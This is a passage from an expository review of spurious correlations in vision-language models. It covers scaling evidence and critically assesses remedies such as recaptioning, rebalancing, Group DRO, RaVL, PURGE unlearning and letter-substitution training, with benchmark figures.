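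### From contrastive models to current generative ones

It's much less clear that these trends apply to generative models. Current chat assistants are much larger than the contrastive models in either study. They also learn from text without images and from questions and answers, and many can reason before they reply.

By 2024, several generative models had scored far above the contrastive ones on Kamath and colleagues' tests. Parameter count doesn't explain the differences well. Qwen-VL and its successor Qwen2-VL both have a version with about 7 billion parameters, but the newer model improved from 47.1% to 98.3% on spatial relations, from 24.2% to 56.1% on negation, and from 67.5% to 84.0% on time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on spatial relations, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the more capable model in the same series, scored 92.0%.

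By contrast, LLaVA-1.5 came in two sizes with similar training. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its spatial score from 37.6% to 61.7%, but changed its counting and time scores by only about two points and lowered its negation score by five. Increasing a generative model's size can therefore improve one skill without improving others.

The companies behind the strongest models haven't published enough about their training data to show where the gains came from. They may have collected captions that mention positions and counts, generated such examples by computer, or trained the models directly on similar questions. Larger models and more computation may have helped too, but nobody outside the companies can separate these causes. The high scores therefore show that generative models can learn these skills, but not that scale produced them.

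No study has compared spurious associations across matched groups of generative models, as has been done for contrastive models. On the original SpuriVerse questions, where misleading features had caused GPT-4o's errors, Yang and colleagues found that the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 tied for the highest score with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. All 15 models they tested, from small open ones to o3, had trouble with misleading features, so greater general ability hadn't removed the problem by mid-2025.

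## Changing the captions, the sampling or the training

Developers who can't rely on scale can rewrite the captions, change how often a model trains on particular images, or change how training responds to those images. Many of these remedies work on the association they were designed for. But models trained on web data learn more associations than anyone could list, so a remedy is much more useful if it also works on ones its designers didn't anticipate.

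### Rewriting the captions

Recaptioning replaces or supplements alt-text with descriptions written by a captioning model. ShareGPT4V, for example, used captions from GPT-4V to train a captioning model, which then described 1.2 million images. These captions average 169 tokens, compared with about 14 for COCO's.

Machine-written captions can still omit most of a picture's details. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp", which is correct but leaves out the cat's markings, the lamp's ceramic base and the grain of the wood. The paper recommends including visible parts, materials, counts and positions, without adding plausible details that the picture doesn't support. Otherwise, a captioning model that has learned to associate dogs with four legs might write "four legs" under a picture of a five-legged dog.

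Training on richer captions mainly helps models match images to rich captions. *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) uses role play to make machine-written captions more varied. It improved retrieval (finding the image for a caption, or the reverse) by 7.48 percentage points over Long-CLIP, an earlier model trained on about as many long captions. But Role-SynthCLIP's average zero-shot classification accuracy was 69.62%, slightly below the original CLIP's 70.30%.

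CLIP also makes little use of descriptions of parts. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports that CLIP relies on the class name in a description and largely ignores details such as "fluffy tails". According to *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), the weakness is probably in the text encoder, because LLaVA could identify parts much better from the output of CLIP's image encoder. Training on detailed captions doesn't fully solve this. *MulCLIP* (2025) describes a model trained on long captions and tested on descriptions that differ in a word or so, such as a colour or a material. On the hardest questions, the model chose the right description only 19.24% of the time.

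Kamath and colleagues tested whether supplying omitted information improves a generative model. When they had asked people to mention counts, 39% of the captions did, so they built a fine-tuning set with 39% counting data by combining 9,000 counting questions from an existing dataset with 17,138 examples from LLaVA-1.5's own training data. One pass through this set raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's counting accuracy from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% for a set of the same size with only 6.9% counting data.

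The 3.7-point difference between the two sets amounts to about 19 of the 507 test images, a small gain for almost six times as much counting data. The added examples were questions about numbers, so the result shows that practice in counting helps. It doesn't show whether better captions would help, and the test measured only counting.

### A shortcut in long captions

Long captions can also create a new shortcut. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues point out in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (CVPR 2026) that people and models usually begin a long caption with a one-sentence summary. If the summary is enough to pick out the right image in a training batch, the loss is already low, and using the details that follow reduces it only slightly.

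Long-CLIP extends CLIP's text limit from 77 to 248 tokens. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of each caption reduced its retrieval accuracy by 9.7 points, and removing the first sentence reduced it by 17.1 points. Removing a sentence also removes information, so the swap is better evidence of a shortcut. On average, images were slightly more similar to their summaries (0.320) than to their whole captions (0.308).

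The preference for early words existed before the training on long captions. Adding copies of "This is a photo." before a description lowered retrieval accuracy in all four contrastive models tested, none of which had this extra training. Models probably learned to rely on the first few words from short captions, and long captions that begin with a summary did little to discourage this.

Lavoie and colleagues' remedy, DeBias-CLIP, trains on each full caption together with a shortened version. To shorten a caption, they remove the summary, pick some of the remaining sentences at random, and put blank tokens in front so that the words appear in later positions. In an example from Mila's *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*, the model finds the right picture using details such as the colour of a cat's paws.

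Most of the improvement on long captions comes from removing the summary. On one retrieval test, training Long-CLIP for longer raised accuracy from 71.4% to 75.2%, and removing the summary raised it to 80.9%. The other two steps lowered it slightly, to 79.7%, but helped with short captions. The loss from swapping sentences fell from 9.7 to 3.5 points for OpenAI's CLIP, but stayed above 6 points for two Google models.

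This remedy works on several models, but only against a pattern that someone has already noticed. A developer who has one model rewrite a billion captions may introduce similar patterns. Standard tests can miss them because many test captions also begin with a summary, as Lavoie and colleagues note.

### Rebalancing the images

Rebalancing changes how often a model trains on each kind of image. Limiting the number of pairs per search term, as OpenAI did, doesn't change the share of polar bears on snow. Breaking the link between polar bears and snow requires balancing the combinations of animal and background. If 500 of 10,000 polar bear photographs have no snow, a developer could discard 9,000 of the snowy ones or use each of the 500 others 19 times. Discarding photographs wastes data, and repeating them makes the model more likely to memorise the repeated ones.

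Doing this for every combination is impractical. For 20,000 concepts, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{20{,}000\times 19{,}999}{2}\approx 200\text{ million}.$$

Web photographs are concentrated on common pairs, and there may be almost none of a muffin with a rifle. If the pairs were spread evenly, 400 million photographs of ten things each would cover every pair 90 times, because each photograph covers 45 pairs. Balancing the pairs would still leave the far more numerous combinations of three things unbalanced. Qu and Xie call a corpus balanced over all combinations intractable for this reason. Image generators could supply the rare pairs, but they learned from similar data and may have similar associations.

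Balancing works better when the combinations are few and known, as Kirichenko and colleagues found on Waterbirds. The closest controlled evidence for image-text models comes from Varma and colleagues, who fine-tuned contrastive models on COCO images chosen so that a particular object usually accompanied a particular class. Across 106 such cases, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 31.0% worst-group accuracy and 64.6% overall accuracy. Upsampling, which uses underrepresented examples more often, raised these to 37.7% and 66.7%.

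Upsampling did not reduce overall accuracy here, but the test images were meant to have no link between the object and the class, so the model lost no accuracy by ignoring the object. Accuracy might have fallen on images like the training data, where the object was a useful clue. Nobody seems to have trained a model from scratch on a web corpus with balanced pairs, so the side effects at that scale are unknown.

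### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

Group reweighting changes how much each example counts in training. The best-known method is Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. Group DRO divides the training images by class and context, then repeatedly gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The 56 images of waterbirds on land therefore influence training much more than they would if every image counted equally.

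In last-layer retraining, a developer collects a small set of images in which the context doesn't predict the class and uses it to train a new last layer, keeping the rest of the network frozen. Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that this helps only if the network has already learned the relevant feature.

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach with CLIP in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*. They froze both encoders and trained only the projection layers, which convert the encoders' outputs into the vectors that CLIP compares. In early trials, this gave better average and worst-group accuracy than training the encoders too. The table shows their results on Waterbirds for a smaller model (ResNet-50) and a larger one (ViT-L/14). Their own method adds terms to CLIP's loss that separate the vectors of different classes and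 backgrounds.

| Training method (accuracy in %) | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.9 | 90.8 | 34.0 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary classifier training | 54.4 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 96.8 |
| Group DRO | 73.7 | 83.3 | 90.8 | 94.1 |
| CLIP's contrastive loss | 77.1 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 97.2 |
| Their own method | 77.5 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 97.1 |

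Compared with ordinary classifier training, Group DRO raised the smaller model's worst-group accuracy by 19 points but lowered its average accuracy by 10. It raised the larger model's worst-group accuracy by 33 points and lowered its average by only 3. The average reflects the mix of groups in training, where the background usually matches the bird, so a model that stops using the background is likely to lose some average accuracy.

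Training with CLIP's contrastive loss and no reweighting did about as well as Group DRO. But the researchers ended each run at the point where worst-group accuracy on a separate set of images was highest, so even the runs without reweighting used labels showing which backgrounds were misleading.

Methods that need such labels can correct only associations that someone has identified. For example, Yang, Nushi and colleagues found that CLIP was about 69 points less accurate on babies' pacifiers when no baby was in the picture. They fine-tuned it on just two classes, pacifiers and water bottles, and worst-group accuracy rose from 30.8% to 96.2%. Ordinary classifier training did as well as their own method. But this doesn't show whether CLIP got better at recognising can openers without cans, another weakness they listed. They also found that CLIP hadn't learned the association between hair colour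 and gender that researchers often study with CelebA, so a list of associations from one kind of model may not apply to another.

### Finding and repairing image regions

RaVL, the method that Varma and colleagues developed, looks for the misleading feature itself, so nobody has to name it in advance:

1. Divide labelled images into regions and group the regions with similar vectors. One group might contain flowers and another butterflies.
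2. For each group, compare the model's accuracy on images of the same class with and without such a region. Also check how often a region from the group is the one that best matches the model's wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the model with a loss that makes the other regions more similar to the correct class and the suspicious regions less similar to the class they usually accompany.

In the same 106 cases, RaVL achieved a worst-group accuracy of 40.8%, 3.1 points higher than upsampling. The "8.2%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative. The first two steps had found the planted association most reliably in these cases, and across a wider set of 192, RaVL's lead was only 1.3 points. The search also used the true locations of the objects, which a developer working with web images wouldn't have.

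RaVL found some unexpected associations in existing models. One CLIP model was 48.2 points more accurate at recognising fast-food restaurants when the picture included a shop sign with text. A person still has to decide whether such a sign is a spurious feature or a reasonable clue. The repair step corrects only the highest-ranked feature, and Varma and colleagues didn't test whether this reduced the model's reliance on other features.

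### Unlearning links between objects and backgrounds

Unlearning trains an existing model to stop giving certain answers while preserving others. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), from August, applies this to generative models with a method called PURGE. The most successful version has three steps:

1. A language model suggests things that usually accompany an object, and a detector looks for them in photographs.
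2. Photographs of the object without its usual company go into a "retain" set. Photographs of the usual company without the object go into a "forget" set.
3. The model answers whether the object is present. Training makes "yes" more likely on the retain set and less likely on the forget set.

The loss for the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}=-E_{\text{retain}}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x)\big]+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,E_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(\text{yes}\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

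*x* is a picture and a question, $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta$ is the model in training. *E* is an average over the set, λ controls the strength of forgetting, and β controls how sharply the penalty rises. The second term approaches zero once the model is much less likely than the original to answer "yes", so examples that training has already corrected have little further effect.

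On new images sorted in the same way, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL. Both models' overall accuracy rose by more than 20 points. When a picture showed the things that usually appear with an object but not the object itself, LLaVA-1.6 wrongly reported the object 19.8% of the time, down from 56.0%.

Results on other benchmarks also improved, but some of those benchmarks resemble the training data. On Causal-HalBench, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on absent objects in the original photographs rose from 81.1% to 93.3%, but those photographs come from COCO, as do many of PURGE's training images. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about objects, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 98.1%. The reported figures imply that about two-thirds of LLaVA-1.6's original errors on POPE were failures to recognise objects that were present, so much of the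 gain must come from something other than fewer false reports of absent objects, perhaps practice with this type of question.

MM-SpuBench is less similar to the training task, because it asks which of several features best identifies an object. LLaVA-1.6 improved from 59.7% to 71.9% in one of the paper's tables and to 78.3% in another. Yang and colleagues, who built SpuriVerse, argue that a model may choose the right feature on this test and still use a different one to recognise the object.

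PURGE changed fewer than 1% of answers from right to wrong on three benchmarks. But all three focus on hallucination or misleading features, so they don't measure how much the training harms performance on ordinary questions.

### Hiding the words from a language model

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, tried to keep a language model's associations from affecting its logic. Their method uses GPT-4o-mini to replace each event or thing in a problem with a random capital letter, so "Every cat is a reptile" might become "Every K is an R". A smaller model then trains on these abstract problems, and new problems go through the same replacement before the model answers them.

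They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. Some problems agreed with common sense, some contradicted it, and others used meaningless words. The table shows results for models trained only on the answers to commonsense problems.

| Training data | Method | Commonsense (%) | Contradicts common sense (%) | Meaningless words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
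| 100 examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.75 | 61.50 | 71.25 |
| 100 examples | Letters | 89.00 | 83.75 | 88.75 |
| 90% of the dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.00 | 58.00 | 77.25 |
| 90% of the dataset | Letters | 99.25 | 91.50 | 95.50 |

Further ordinary training didn't help with problems that contradicted common sense, because the extra examples contained the same link between the wording and the answer. Replacing the words with letters helped a great deal. It also works for words that never appeared in training, since the model receives only the letters.

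Gui and Ji state that accuracy on commonsense problems falls by no more than 3%, but with 100 examples it fell by 10.75 points. Their method also hides the associations without removing them from the model. The method suits logic problems, where the answer doesn't depend on what the words mean. It wouldn't work for a question about where someone was born, because replacing the name with a letter would remove the information needed to answer.

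### Two tests of transfer

Qu and Xie tested whether training can stop an unusual accompanying object from misleading CLIP. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet photographs, pasting a small picture of another object into each one while keeping the original label. On new photographs edited in the same way, the accuracy gap between the most common and the rarest object pairs was 1 point, compared with 10 for the original CLIP. Some of the reduction may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet itself, because the original CLIP had no fine-tuning.

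Training on the edited photographs rather than unedited ones made little difference on generated scenes, where the two objects appeared together naturally. The model may have learned only to ignore small pasted pictures, which are easy to recognise by their edges. Success on edited images therefore isn't good evidence of a general remedy, though the result doesn't rule out training that generalises.

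Yang and colleagues instead tested whether training on some spurious associations helps models with others. They divided SpuriVerse's 124 cases by type of association, fine-tuned two models on most of them, and tested the models on about 25 held-out cases. They trained some versions on the original questions, some on the generated images with misleading features, and some on a mix of those images and ordinary questions.

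| Fine-tuning data (accuracy in %) | Llama 3.2 11B, held-out cases | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, held-out cases | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original SpuriVerse questions | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Mixed set | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

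Training on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on held-out cases, which used real photographs and associations absent from the training set. Training on ordinary questions had little effect, so practice with the question format can't explain the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned more generally to avoid shortcuts and use the whole scene.

Much of the gain could come simply from models learning to distrust their first choice, since the most tempting answer is wrong in every SpuriVerse question. Random guessing scores 40.7%, so if every question has either two or four options, about 63% have two. A model that rejected the tempting answer and guessed among the others would then score about 75%, close to the 78% and 80% achieved. But a model that always did this would do very badly on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. Accuracy on those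 questions fell much less than that, so the models must have learned something more selective.

The two results are compatible because the tests held different things constant between training and testing. Qu and Xie tested the same kind of problem in a new kind of image, and the improvement almost disappeared. In SpuriVerse, the associations were new but the questions still had a tempting wrong answer, and most of the improvement remained. Neither result shows that a model will stop relying on context when both the association and the type of task are unfamiliar.

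A stronger test would pair questions in which a prominent feature is misleading with similar ones in which it points to the right answer. For example, one picture might show an umbrella in sunshine and another an umbrella in rain. A model that simply avoided the obvious answer would get the rain picture wrong.

### The cost of ignoring context

The fall in accuracy on ordinary questions suggests that discarding context hurts performance. Yang and colleagues also found that training on a larger share of misleading examples increased both the gains on held-out cases and the losses on ordinary questions. They infer that the models had been using shortcuts to answer many ordinary questions correctly. Fine-tuning may also have damaged other abilities, which would account for some of the losses.

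The value of such training therefore depends on how often context misleads the model in use. After training on generated images, Qwen gained 43 points on held-out cases and lost 14 on ordinary questions, so its average score would rise only if more than about 24% of the questions it received were like the held-out cases. For Llama, the break-even point is about 30%. The mixed set lowers these figures to 19% for Qwen and 23% for Llama. Misleading questions are probably much rarer than this in everyday use, though a developer might accept a lower average score to avoid certain dangerous errors.

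The earlier bear example shows the same trade-off. Labelling bears by the ground instead of by shape raised accuracy by 12.5 points on ordinary photographs and lowered it by 30 points on zoo photographs. Labelling by shape therefore gives higher overall accuracy only if more than about 29% of the photographs come from the zoo.
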